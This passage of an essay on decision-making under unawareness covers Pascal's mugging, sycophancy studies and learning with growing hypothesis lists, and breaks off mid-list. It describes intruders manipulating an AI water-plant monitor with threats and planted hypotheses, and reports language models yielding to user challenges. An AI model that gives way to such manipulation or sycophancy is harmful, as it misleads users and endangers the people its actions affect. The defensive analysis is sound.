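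Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that swerves. They argue that if Alice accepts her new prior, she must accept being exploited sometimes, because she expects the alternative to be worse. This is convincing if the prior is sound. But suppose only one opponent in 20 is crazy. Alice would then average −0.5 by always daring, but she swerves and gets −1 because she overestimated the danger. Her opponents gain whenever she mistakenly puts the probability of a crazy opponent above 1/10. If she splits her credence equally between normal and crazy, as a principle of indifference recommends, that probability is already 1/2. If she gives crazy opponents only 0.03, the share that the monitor reserved for new causes, she expects an average of −0.3 from daring and keeps to her plan.

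Macé and colleagues worry about this problem because AI systems may be under pressure to commit early. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, and for the same reason an AI might adopt a bargaining strategy before it has thought of every kind of opponent. Their more realistic version of the crazy driver is someone who has committed to a position because of a view of fairness that the AI never conceived of. A closed-minded AI could end up in a disastrous conflict with such a person.

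An open-minded agent might decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons: open-mindedness takes more computation, it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to a closed-minded agent. For example, a fixed plan may be easier for others to simulate and therefore work better as a commitment.

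### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Alice's opponent has to get her prior above 1/10 to make her swerve, but someone who can invent the stakes can exploit an agent whose prior is far lower. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God.

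Suppose someone messages the monitor, threatening to kill N people unless it drains the reservoir. Draining the reservoir would do as much harm as ten deaths, and the monitor's credence in the threat is only 10⁻¹⁵. If N is 10¹⁸, refusing leads to 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 expected deaths, so a monitor that minimizes expected harm drains the reservoir. If its credence were a million times lower, the sender could offset that by naming an N a million times larger.

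A prior that gives more complex hypotheses lower probability doesn't prevent this, because huge numbers can have short descriptions. Suppose replacing 10¹⁰ with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ takes ten extra bits. The prior probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of victims rises from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

De Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) that this problem can arise without a mugger. He considered agents whose hypotheses include every computable environment and whose utility has no upper or lower limit. Under certain assumptions about the prior, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Expected utility over infinitely many hypotheses is an infinite sum, which has a definite value only if its terms shrink toward zero. Here, some hypotheses involve utilities that grow faster than their credences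 shrink, so the terms don't approach zero and the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

The mugger needs to add only one hypothesis to the monitor's short list to outweigh all the others. So the objection that no real agent has infinitely many hypotheses doesn't rule out the mugging. It shows only that the monitor's sums are always defined.

A more direct remedy is to limit utility. If every outcome has a utility between −B and B, a hypothesis with credence p can change the comparison between two actions by at most 2Bp. If B is a billion lives and p is 10⁻¹⁵, that is two millionths of a life, so the monitor ignores the threat. But an agent near its limit stops caring about further losses. If a billion people are about to die whatever it does, it has no reason to save a billion others. Raising B to 10²⁰ would solve this, but then the same threat could count for as much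 as 200,000 lives, and the mugger would succeed.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the credence instead. If N people's lives depend on a single decision, very few of those people can be the one who makes it. An agent should therefore divide by N its credence that it is the one deciding. If the monitor assigns credence c to a threat against one person, it should assign c/N to a threat against N people. The expected number of deaths is then N × c/N = c, however large N is.

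In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objected that such a leverage penalty can make an agent impossible to convince. Suppose N is 10¹⁰⁰, and the stranger performs miracles that would be 10³⁰ times as probable if his threat were real. The agent's credence in the threat rises only to about c × 10⁻⁷⁰, so it is still practically certain that the threat is empty. But the expected number of deaths is now about c × 10³⁰, so the agent will obey anyway unless c is tiny. The penalty works against a stranger who only talks, but it can give the agent very odd beliefs once there is evidence.

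### How easily language models adopt a suggestion

If the monitor asks a language model to judge new hypotheses, its credences may depend on who suggested them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in about 58 percent of cases. They moved to a correct answer in about 44 percent of all cases and to an incorrect one in about 15 percent. Challenges that cited a source most often moved them to incorrect answers.

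A model that ignored every challenge would have avoided the new errors but missed the corrections, which were about three times as common. But that ratio depends partly on which answers the experimenters challenged and how. An attacker would offer only wrong suggestions and could make up a citation for each.

A change of answer doesn't show how far the underlying credence moved. *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs* (Atwell and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities and compared these with what Bayes' theorem required. When a user favored an outcome, the models gave it a significantly higher probability. In a few cases this happened to reduce their error relative to Bayes' theorem, because their probabilities were inconsistent to begin with.

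Longer conversations can greatly change a model's stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng et al., 2025) measured a 54.7 percent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2 percent after it read texts that argued for the opposing side. Which software tools the models chose to use changed in the same direction, so the effect wasn't limited to what they told the user.

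Models released since then may be harder or easier to persuade. These experiments also measured persuasion more than awareness growth, because the models had probably encountered most of the suggested views in training. The monitor faces a similar danger, though. Its diagnostic module may never have listed the south valve, and the language model that sets the new entry's credence may set it too high because someone proposed the entry confidently.

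### Testing the defenses

The monitor could begin by scoring a suggestion separately from its source. Suppose it gives tampering at the south valve the reserved share of 0.03. The south gauge reads normal, which is ten times less probable if somebody has tampered with that valve than if nobody has. The credence therefore falls to

(0.03 × 0.1) / (0.03 × 0.1 + 0.97 × 1) ≈ 0.003.

The monitor should consider the message as evidence only after that. If an intruder would be as likely to send it when the south valve was untouched as an honest witness would be when the valve had been touched, the message is not evidence for either possibility and the credence stays at 0.003. A designer can also limit sycophancy by giving the hypothesis to a fresh copy of the language model in an unlabeled list, without the message that proposed it.

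The same approach would help the insurance buyer. If she learned from public records that the larger loss had a probability of 0.01, she would pay no more than 111.96, and the insurer's profit would fall from 787.96 to at most 3.96. But this defense works by correcting credences, so it doesn't help Alice, whose credence may have been right. It also doesn't stop the mugger, who needs only a credence above zero.

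Searching for rival hypotheses protects against selective disclosure. When the monitor hears about the south valve, it should list the other valves somebody could have tampered with, including the north valve. It can also consult people with different interests, since competing insurers had a reason to reveal what a single insurer would have hidden. Consulting them fails if they all benefit from the same omission.

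The obvious rival to the mugger's hypothesis is that a stranger will kill N people if the monitor *does* drain the reservoir. The two threats cancel if they are equally credible, but the credences would have to match more closely than anyone can estimate them. If N is 10¹⁸, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ between the two credences amounts to 100 expected deaths, ten times the harm of draining the reservoir.

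Delaying irreversible actions is the best practical defense against the mugger, provided the delay is a fixed rule. If the monitor weighs the value of waiting against the threat, the sender can set a deadline and raise N until the monitor decides not to wait. A rule that the monitor can't drain the reservoir without an engineer's approval prevents this, because it applies however large N is. The drawback is that the water will sometimes stay in the reservoir during a real emergency because nobody is there to approve its release.

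Alice can't use this defense once the cars are moving, because a driver who waits too long has in effect dared. She could delay committing to a plan before the game begins, but an opponent who commits first may have the advantage. At the plant, an intruder who learns that the monitor waits for an engineer after every new warning can keep it waiting by sending repeated warnings.

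## What stops a series of revisions from running away?

An intruder who keeps sending warnings can do more than keep the monitor waiting. Suppose the monitor follows the ratio rule and gives every new possibility a credence of 0.10. Each addition leaves the older hypotheses with nine tenths of what they had. If the evidence favors none of the hypotheses, a sensor fault and a leak together keep

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

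after twenty additions, although the monitor has observed nothing that counts against them. Evidence can restore some of their credence between additions, but the next addition takes a tenth again, however strong that evidence was.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that such additions can spoil an agent's predictions even when the true hypothesis is on its list. Suppose readings are low with probability 0.9, and one of the monitor's hypotheses gives exactly this probability. Every so often, somebody proposes a hypothesis on which the next reading is certain to be normal, and the monitor assigns it probability 0.15. The monitor's probability for a normal reading is then at least 0.15, when it should be 0.10. The next reading will probably refute the new hypothesis, but somebody later proposes another, so the monitor's predictions never settle. The growing list causes this problem, unlike the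 case of the agent that switched forever between two fixed models.

### A limit on the total

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the credences that successive newcomers get on arrival, all below 1. If the evidence favors no hypothesis, the original ones keep

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

after N additions. In the limit, this product is positive exactly when p₁ + p₂ + … has a finite sum. Two inequalities prove it:

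- 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), so the product is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_N)). If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to 0.
- 1 − p ≥ e^(−p/(1 − p)). If the sum never exceeds d and no share exceeds c, the product is at least e^(−d/(1 − c)). A finite sum ensures that there is such a c below 1, because the shares must shrink toward 0.

Sterkenburg and de Heide use the second inequality in their own proof.

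Shrinking shares aren't enough by themselves. If the monitor splits its credence evenly over its whole list, the nth newcomer gets 1/(n + 2), and the two originals keep only 2/(N + 2), which goes to 0. But if the nth newcomer gets 1/(n + 1)², each factor equals n(n + 2)/(n + 1)². Most of the terms cancel, and the originals keep

(N + 2) / (2(N + 1)),

which approaches one half from above. A catch-all also sets a limit. If every newcomer's credence comes out of a reserve of 0.03, the originals keep 0.97 however many newcomers there are.

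The limit has to apply to a newcomer's credence after the agent has scored it on old data. Suppose each newcomer gets half of what remains of the 0.03 reserve, so the tenth has a prior of 0.03/2^10, or about 0.00003. The readings look like fair coin tosses, and 17 have come in since the ninth addition. The tenth newcomer is a hypothesis that lists every reading so far. The older hypotheses gave each of the last 17 readings a probability of 1/2, so the newcomer fits them 2^17, or about 131,000, times better. If the monitor counts this fit in full, the newcomer's credence rises to at least 0.79.

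A stream of such hypotheses can keep an agent's predictions wrong forever, even though the hypotheses' priors have a finite sum. Sterkenburg and de Heide prevent this by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past as well as the agent did. They prove that if an agent follows this rule and has a fixed reserve, then once the true hypothesis is on its list, its probabilities for the next observation will converge to the right ones with probability 1. They leave open whether the same holds for predictions further ahead.

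### What a late truth has to pay

A small share protects the old hypotheses, but it also delays a newcomer that is true. Suppose an intruder makes readings low with probability 2/3, as the tampering hypothesis predicts. A leak, which predicts 0.8, holds all the other credence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the leak hypothesis from the truth is 0.0487, so each reading typically multiplies the odds in favor of tampering by e^0.0487, or about 1.05. If tampering starts with a share p, it draws level with a leak after about

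ln((1 − p) / p) / 0.0487 readings.

For small p, this is proportional to ln(1/p). The table compares four rules.

| Credence of the nth newcomer | Share of the 20th | What the originals keep after 20, on neutral evidence | What they keep in the limit | Hourly readings a true 20th newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 45 |
| Even split, 1/(n + 2) | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0 | 62 |
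| 1/(n + 1)² | 0.0023 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 125 |
| Half of what remains of a 0.03 reserve | 0.00000003 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 356 |

The water-plant figures here, including these, are original calculations, and the general theorems come from the works cited beside them. The delay grows slowly as a newcomer's share shrinks. Under the last rule, the twentieth newcomer's share is millions of times smaller than under the first, but the delay is only about eight times as long. Still, 356 hours is about 15 days, long enough for an intruder to do a lot of damage.

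### Forecasters who join late

Computer scientists measure this price without assuming that any hypothesis is true. In their terms, an expert is any source of forecasts, and a learner averages the experts' forecasts using weights. The learner's regret toward an expert is its own total loss minus the expert's. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, let new experts join at any time. Their algorithm, GrowingHedge, gives expert i a positive weight π_i when it joins and treats its earlier record as equal to the learner's. Counting from the time it joins,

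regret toward expert i ≤ (1/η) × ln((π₁ + … + π_M) / π_i),

where M is the number of experts so far. The bound holds for any sequence of observations, including one chosen by an adversary, and the learner doesn't need to know how many experts will come. It does assume that the loss is exp-concave, which means that e^(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast for some positive η. Squared error on a bounded range meets this condition. So does the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability that the learner gave to what happened, for which η = 1.

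The logarithmic score also shows why such a bound holds. If a learner predicts with a weighted average of experts, and one expert has weight w, the average gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that expert gave it. The learner's loss can therefore exceed the expert's by at most ln(1/w).

This result makes the finite-sum condition less important for prediction than it first appears. Equal weights have no finite sum, and they give a bound of ln M for M experts, or about 6.9 for a thousand. If the ith expert gets weight 1/i², the weights have a finite sum, and the bound for the thousandth expert never exceeds about 14.3, however long the list grows. But equal weights give that expert a smaller bound until the list has more than 1.6 million experts. Mourtada and Maillard note that weights with a finite sum generally lead to bounds that are worse or harder to interpret.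 So an old hypothesis can lose nearly all its share to newcomers without much harm to the monitor's long-run predictions, provided readings greatly outnumber newcomers. The share matters more when the monitor has to act on a single alarm.

The monitor loses more with constant shares of 0.10. Each addition can increase its loss relative to an old hypothesis by up to ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. With one addition per reading, that is more than twice the 0.0487 per reading it would lose by treating tampering as a leak. With one addition per hundred readings, the added loss is about 0.001 per reading, which hardly matters.

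*Computable universal online learning* (2025) gives a method that adds experts from an infinite list at increasingly long intervals. The tenth expert joins after about a thousand rounds, and the time of entry roughly doubles for each one after that. A regret bound applies to each expert once it has joined. This suits an agent that can choose when to consider its own ideas, but Mourtada and Maillard point out that such a schedule doesn't work when experts arrive more regularly.

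### Getting in first, or getting in ten times

Any rule that sets shares by order of arrival favors the hypotheses suggested first. Suppose the nth newcomer gets 1/(n + 1)², and an intruder suggests 99 harmless hypotheses before the engineer mentions tampering. Tampering then starts at about 0.0001 instead of 0.25. If none of the harmless hypotheses predicts better than a leak, tampering needs about 189 readings instead of 23 to become as probable as a leak, which gives the intruder almost an extra week.

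Someone can also raise an idea's total probability by splitting it into many versions. For example, ten versions of "tampering at the south valve" might differ only in the intruder's tool. If each newcomer gets 0.10, together they would get 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Under the 1/(n + 1)² rule they would get 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a single version. A reserve of 0.03 would keep their total below 0.03, but they would use nearly all of it and leave little for honest suggestions.

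A version that only adds detail is a refinement, so it should take its credence from the hypothesis it refines. Mourtada and Maillard describe earlier research on "branching experts" that follows this pattern, with each existing expert splitting into several that may later diverge. The monitor must first recognize which hypotheses are versions of others. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which uses a language model to propose scientific models, removes duplicates from its list. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) instructs its language model to propose three "distinct, non-equivalent hypotheses", of which at most one may refine a model already on the list. That instruction would do little against an intruder who writes the hypotheses himself.

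Another approach is to make the number of names matter less. Chernov and Vovk (2010), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, prove a bound that depends on the fraction of experts that are good. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction ε of the experts have a total loss of at most L after T rounds, their learner's loss is at most

L + 2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T.

If every expert appears under a hundred names, ε stays the same, but an attacker can lower it by adding only bad experts. Adding 990 bad experts to a list of ten with one good expert reduces ε from 0.1 to 0.001. Over 10,000 rounds, this raises the allowance above L from about 1,000 to about 1,230, so the attack has a limited effect. However, the bound is for experts who are all present from the start.

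### Weights that ignore the order of arrival

Weights based on description length, like those in Solomonoff's prior, don't depend on the order in which hypotheses arrive. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write always gets a weight of 2^(−L). The agent divides each weight by the total for its current list to get credences.

Kraft's inequality guarantees that these weights never add up to more than 1, provided no description is the beginning of another. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular description of L bits is 2^(−L), which is that description's weight. The sequence can't begin with two different descriptions, because one would have to be the beginning of the other, so the chances add up to at most 1. If "sensor fault" and "leak" take two bits each, their weights add up to 1/2. Together they then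 keep at least half the credence however many hypotheses are added, as long as the evidence doesn't favor any hypothesis over another.

This removes the advantage of being proposed first, but only from the weights. If the monitor doesn't score new hypotheses on old data, when a hypothesis is added still determines which readings count for or against it. Scoring every hypothesis on all the data removes that dependence. Hypotheses made to fit the data are then less of a risk, because they take longer to describe.

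The weights still depend on the language. Seven extra bits in the description of a true tampering hypothesis would delay it by about 100 readings (7 × ln 2 / 0.0487). A designer has to choose the language before any suggestions come in, or an intruder could coin a short word for "tampering at the south valve". But a language chosen in advance may have no short expression for a really new idea. Synonyms also cause trouble, because "tampering", "sabotage" and "meddling" would each get a weight.

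*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) favors hypotheses with simple descriptions in ordinary language, then translates them into code to calculate how well they fit. Ordinary language has short words for many things people care about, including sabotage, but people can say the same thing in many ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a much cruder length test. Its language-model agents discard any proposed belief longer than 30 characters, to keep bad responses off the list.

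### Dropping hypotheses and taking them back

An agent with limited memory can't keep every hypothesis it has considered. It loses nothing by discarding those that the evidence has strictly ruled out, but most failed hypotheses have only become very improbable.

*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) describes an algorithm that compares each expert with an imaginary forecaster, which follows whichever expert on the current list did best in each stretch of time. If the expert hasn't beaten this forecaster, the others "cover" it and the algorithm may drop it. The algorithm also keeps sampling experts at random from the full set, so a dropped one can return. With memory for S of n experts, regret over T rounds is about √(nT/S), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 experts and a million rounds, memory for 100 experts gives a regret of about 10,000,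 or 0.01 per round.

That result assumes an adversary who fixes the losses in advance. Peng and Rubinstein prove that if the adversary can react to the agent's choices, as an intruder watching the plant might, the agent needs memory for roughly √n experts to make its average regret vanish.

Good predictions don't guarantee that the right explanation stays on the list. Suppose an intruder works only at night, so readings are low with probability 0.8 at night and 0.5 by day. The leak hypothesis gives the right probability at night, and the sensor-fault hypothesis gives the right one by day. If the stretches of time match day and night, these two hypotheses cover "an intruder who comes at night", and the monitor may drop the intruder hypothesis. It could keep predicting the gauge well by switching between two false explanations, but it would never send a guard.

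An agent may also lose a hypothesis for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis's accuracy. *Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019) gives the example of laws that prohibit using experts that discriminate. It measures a learner's regret against the best ranking of experts, where following a ranking means always using the highest-ranked expert still available. If experts disappear on m occasions in an unknown order, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee over T rounds with K experts is of order √(mT ln K). A learner can achieve this by restarting after each disappearance, though Shayestehmanesh and colleagues note that restarting can waste what the learner has learned.

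Designers can reduce the risk by archiving hypotheses instead of deleting them. Every fifth round, *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* lets its language model revive up to two retired models. The system refits each one from its prior to all the current data, because its old score would be out of date. *Model Discovery Agent* keeps only the models with the most evidence behind them, and describes this pruning as a search procedure that doesn't preserve the correct Bayesian credences.

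### An agent that hardly moves

A hypothesis can stay on the list and still be very hard to revive. Suppose a long run of sensor faults has reduced the monitor's credence in a leak to 10^(−12), and then a pipe breaks. The monitor would need about 143 readings before it assigned a leak the same probability as a sensor fault. If its credence in a leak could never fall below 0.001, it would need only 36.

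The fixed-share rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed in 1998, sets a floor under the credence of each hypothesis. After each observation, the agent redistributes a small fraction of its total credence across the whole list. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a regret bound of order m ln(KT) for losses such as the logarithmic score, where K is the number of experts, T is the number of observations, and regret is measured against the best sequence of experts that switches at most m times. Mourtada and Maillard extend the rule to growing lists.

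Fixed share doesn't help a true new hypothesis if its starting credence and floor are both tiny. In that case, it may be better to limit how often the monitor adds hypotheses than to keep reducing their shares. *Model Discovery Agent* requests new models only when the error of its best current one exceeds a threshold. Suppose the monitor similarly waits for a failed predictive check, gets one false alarm a year, and adds one hypothesis with a credence of 0.10 each time. False alarms then increase its loss by at most 0.105 over a year of 8,760 readings, while a true new hypothesis needs only about 45 readings to reach the same credence as a leak.

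These shares have no finite sum, so they don't guarantee that the original hypotheses keep a positive credence forever when the evidence is neutral. But a year of readings will usually refute a false newcomer before the next one arrives, unless the newcomer makes nearly the same predictions as a true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorem doesn't cover when to add hypotheses, which they describe as a tension between the risk of keeping poor hypotheses and the risk of adding false ones. An intruder who can disturb the gauges can exploit the first risk by keeping the readings close enough to normal that the checks never fail, or the second by making the checks fail often.

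## What have AI systems done when their model was incomplete?

The monitor learned of tampering because an engineer happened to mention it. Computer scientists have designed agents that find missing possibilities by searching for them, taking advice or running into them, and have proved how well some of them eventually perform. More recently, researchers have tested what language models do when a rule they have found stops working.

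### Searching for actions nobody listed

The agents that researchers have proved results about work in a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study an agent that doesn't know all of its actions. They regard unknown states as the easier problem, because the agent discovers a state by arriving in it, and standard algorithms can then handle it. But the agent can't take an action it doesn't know about. So they add an "explore" action, which stands for whatever the agent does to find new actions, such as pressing random keys in a video game.

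Let D(t) be the probability that the tth attempt to explore reveals a new action, given that one remains to be found and the earlier attempts failed. The probability that n attempts all fail is then

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(n)).

Halpern, Rong and Saxena prove that the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible if D(1) + D(2) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this. Whether a sum is finite also determined whether old hypotheses keep any credence as new ones arrive. A finite sum was desirable in that case because it protected the old hypotheses, but here it means that the agent may never find what it is missing.

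| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Attempts for a 99.99% chance | Chance of never succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 299 | 917 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 19 | 9,999 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Out of reach | Out of reach | 1/2 |

The last row is Halpern, Rong and Saxena's own example. Their agent fails half the time even though it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action is worth.

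How D changes depends on the search. When someone is looking for the power button on a new phone, each failed attempt improves the chance that the next will succeed, because fewer places remain. In a search for a proof, the chance falls, because each failure suggests that there may be no proof.

The URMAX algorithm builds on an earlier one that treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward. URMAX treats exploring for new actions the same way, but stops exploring in a state once the sum of D over its attempts there reaches ln(4N/δ). D is the chance that an attempt finds a new action if there is one to find, N is the number of states, and δ is an acceptable risk of failure. With 10 states, a risk of 0.05 and a constant D of 0.01, URMAX would explore in a state 669 times before stopping.

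URMAX requires D but not the number of missing actions. A designer can calculate D when the agent searches a finite list at random, such as a helicopter's possible control settings, but nobody has such a list of the ways an intruder might interfere with a water plant.

### Learning from an expert's advice

In Innes and Lascarides (2019), *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, the agent describes each state with variables, such as whether it is raining, and starts out unaware of some variables as well as some actions. An expert who knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake watches it work. The agent can discover what it is missing in three ways:

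- **A better action.** When the agent does badly enough, the expert names an action that would have been better. The agent may never have heard of it.
- **Conflicting advice.** The expert recommends different actions in two situations that look identical to the agent. The agent asks which variable differed.
- **Conflicting rewards.** Two situations that look identical bring different rewards. The agent asks which other variable affects the reward.

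Suppose an engineer tells the monitor on Monday that it should have patched the pipe instead of restarting the sensor, and on Tuesday that it should have done the opposite. If the monitor's records for the two days match, they must be missing a variable, and the monitor can ask what it is. It doesn't have to consider whether the conflict is noise, because the expert is assumed to be infallible. A real engineer might have been wrong on Tuesday, but Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

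Once the agent has discovered a variable Z, it has to judge what Z influences. For each variable it already knew, it had credences about which set of variables were its causes. It now multiplies each of these credences by 1 − ρ, and gives ρ times the old credence to the same set with Z added. Innes and Lascarides set ρ to 0.1. Suppose the monitor had credence 0.6 that the pressure depends on the pump alone and 0.4 that it depends on the pump and the weather. After learning that valves can be open or shut, it would have:

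| Causes of the pressure | Credence |
|---|---|
| Pump | 0.54 |
| Pump and weather | 0.36 |
| Pump and valve | 0.06 |
| Pump, weather and valve | 0.04 |

This is the ratio rule with a fixed share of 0.10 for the new possibility. Innes and Lascarides cite Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism as the general idea. Their agent also discards its old counts, because it never recorded Z, and replaces them with a few imaginary observations that match what it had learned. This saves computation, but the agent can't check whether Z explains its old data better.

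Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot fetches coffee and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. This problem has 256 combinations of state and action, and the agent starts aware of only one of the six variables and one of the four actions. In the larger one, a factory shapes, paints and joins parts. This problem has 774,144 combinations, and the agent starts aware of one of the 14 variables and four of the 14 actions.

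In both problems the agent learned optimal behavior faster than a version that reset its model after every discovery. But no agent in the experiment used a different share or changed the old ratios, so the results don't show that the ratio rule is better than the alternatives.

The experiment also showed that what the robot learned depended heavily on the expert's patience. A more tolerant expert never told the coffee robot about the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough. This hardly affected the robot's performance, since an umbrella made only a small difference. But an engineer who steps in only when performance is poor would also leave a rare danger out of the monitor's model until it caused harm.

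### Giving a new state the average value

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study the case that Halpern, Rong and Saxena considered easier, in which an agent reaches a state it didn't know existed. The agent knows nothing about this state, so it sets the state's initial value to the average of its value estimates for the states it already knows. It then learns from experience as usual.

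They measure the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Every term grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward 0.

The first two terms also appear in the bound for the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted, which knows all the states from the start. The third term comes from unawareness. It is √(HS/A) times the first, so it is no larger than the first only if there are at least H × S actions. With 100 states and episodes of 10 steps, that requires 1,000 actions. With only 10 actions, the third term is ten times the first. Zhu and colleagues' description of their result as "comparable with the best existing methods" therefore holds only in the rather special case where there are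 that many actions, although these are upper limits and the actual losses may be smaller.

The proof also requires the "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state. The algorithm relies on overestimates because it investigates whatever looks promising and lowers the estimate if the true value is lower. Suppose the known states are worth 10, 8 and 6, so a new state starts at their average, 8. If the new state is worth 3, the agent will find out by going back. The agent may have too little reason to return if the state is worth 9.5, a case the homeland condition excludes with high probability.

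Zhu and colleagues defend the condition by comparing their agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet, where exploration is risky and a great find is rare. But if the unknown is almost never better than the average of what the agent has, the agent has little reason to explore. The condition suits a plant that already runs well, where most surprises are bad, but using the average as a starting value there is dangerous. The monitor would assume that contaminated water is about as good as its usual states and would learn otherwise by supplying it to people. Such mistakes are tolerable in the theory because no episode can lose more than a fixed amount.

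The result depends even more on a second assumption, that every action in every state has some minimum probability of leading to every other state. The agent will therefore very probably visit all the states within the first √T episodes, which is the first thousand if T is a million, and its unawareness goes away by itself. That didn't happen for the tribe that performed a ritual every morning, and it doesn't happen for a monitor that always restarts the sensor.

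### Knowing the concept and not thinking of it

Language models rarely lack a concept, but they can still be unaware in Steele and Stefánsson's sense, because they may fail to retrieve a concept they know when they need it. A single word in the prompt can be enough to make them retrieve it. Asking a model whether it considered tampering is therefore a poor test, because the question itself introduces the idea. Researchers instead look at what models propose without a hint.

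Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 language models for hypotheses about scientific puzzles from a large collection of preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then looked for null hypotheses, which predict that one thing has no effect on another. The human authors had proposed one in only 0.8 percent of papers, but every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did.

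Any of these models could write "A has no effect on B" on request. The monitor's equivalent would be never considering that last night's frost was unrelated to the alarm. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned the habit from a scientific literature that seldom publishes negative results.

The models differed more in how varied their hypotheses were. Models that answer immediately tended to propose similar hypotheses, while those that reason first proposed hypotheses about as varied as the human authors'. A designer who wants a long list of candidate explanations should therefore use a reasoning model, and should probably add "these events are unrelated" by hand.

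### Searching among rules

Psychologists study how people discover causal rules using a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The machine can follow a disjunctive rule, where any one of these objects is enough to light it, or a conjunctive rule, where all of them must be on it together. Adults often fail to consider the conjunctive rule when they only watch someone else's tests.

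In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and six language models choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule.

| Who explored | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
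| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and in its successful conjunctive trials it needed about as many tests as adults did (10.4 against 11.2). The other models did worse than adults on the conjunctive rule, some of them much worse. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models fell short of the top human explorers, but they defined top explorers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. All six models are also well behind current ones.

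Choosing tests helped people only if they saw the results of those tests. Under the conjunctive rule, 69 percent of active explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of people who watched another person's tests. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12 percent succeeded. An AI that receives reports on tests it didn't ask for might have a similar problem, though nobody ran this condition on the models.

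*Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models with less confirmation bias, the tendency to test only cases that fit one's current guess, solved a blicket task more often. A prompt called "Think-in-Opposites" raised the success rate of models that reason before answering, but did much less for the others.

Samiei and colleagues' machine allowed only 32 hypotheses (16 sets of objects under each of two rules). Their experiment therefore measured how well people and models searched a short list, and couldn't show what a model does when the truth isn't on it.

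### A rule that changes during the experiment

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) uses a blicket task designed for that purpose. The task has five objects, A to E, and a detector that at first lights up when A and B are both on it. After the detector has lit up a set number of times, such as three, the rule changes without warning. In the easy version, C alone then lights it up, and in the hard version, C, D and E must all be on it. The instructions mention conjunctive and disjunctive rules, but not that a rule can change. An agent has up to 75 actions before it must name the special objects and the type of rule.

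Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- **The plain agent** received only the instructions.
- **The graph agent** also followed a "context graph" with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer. It could go back to an earlier stage.
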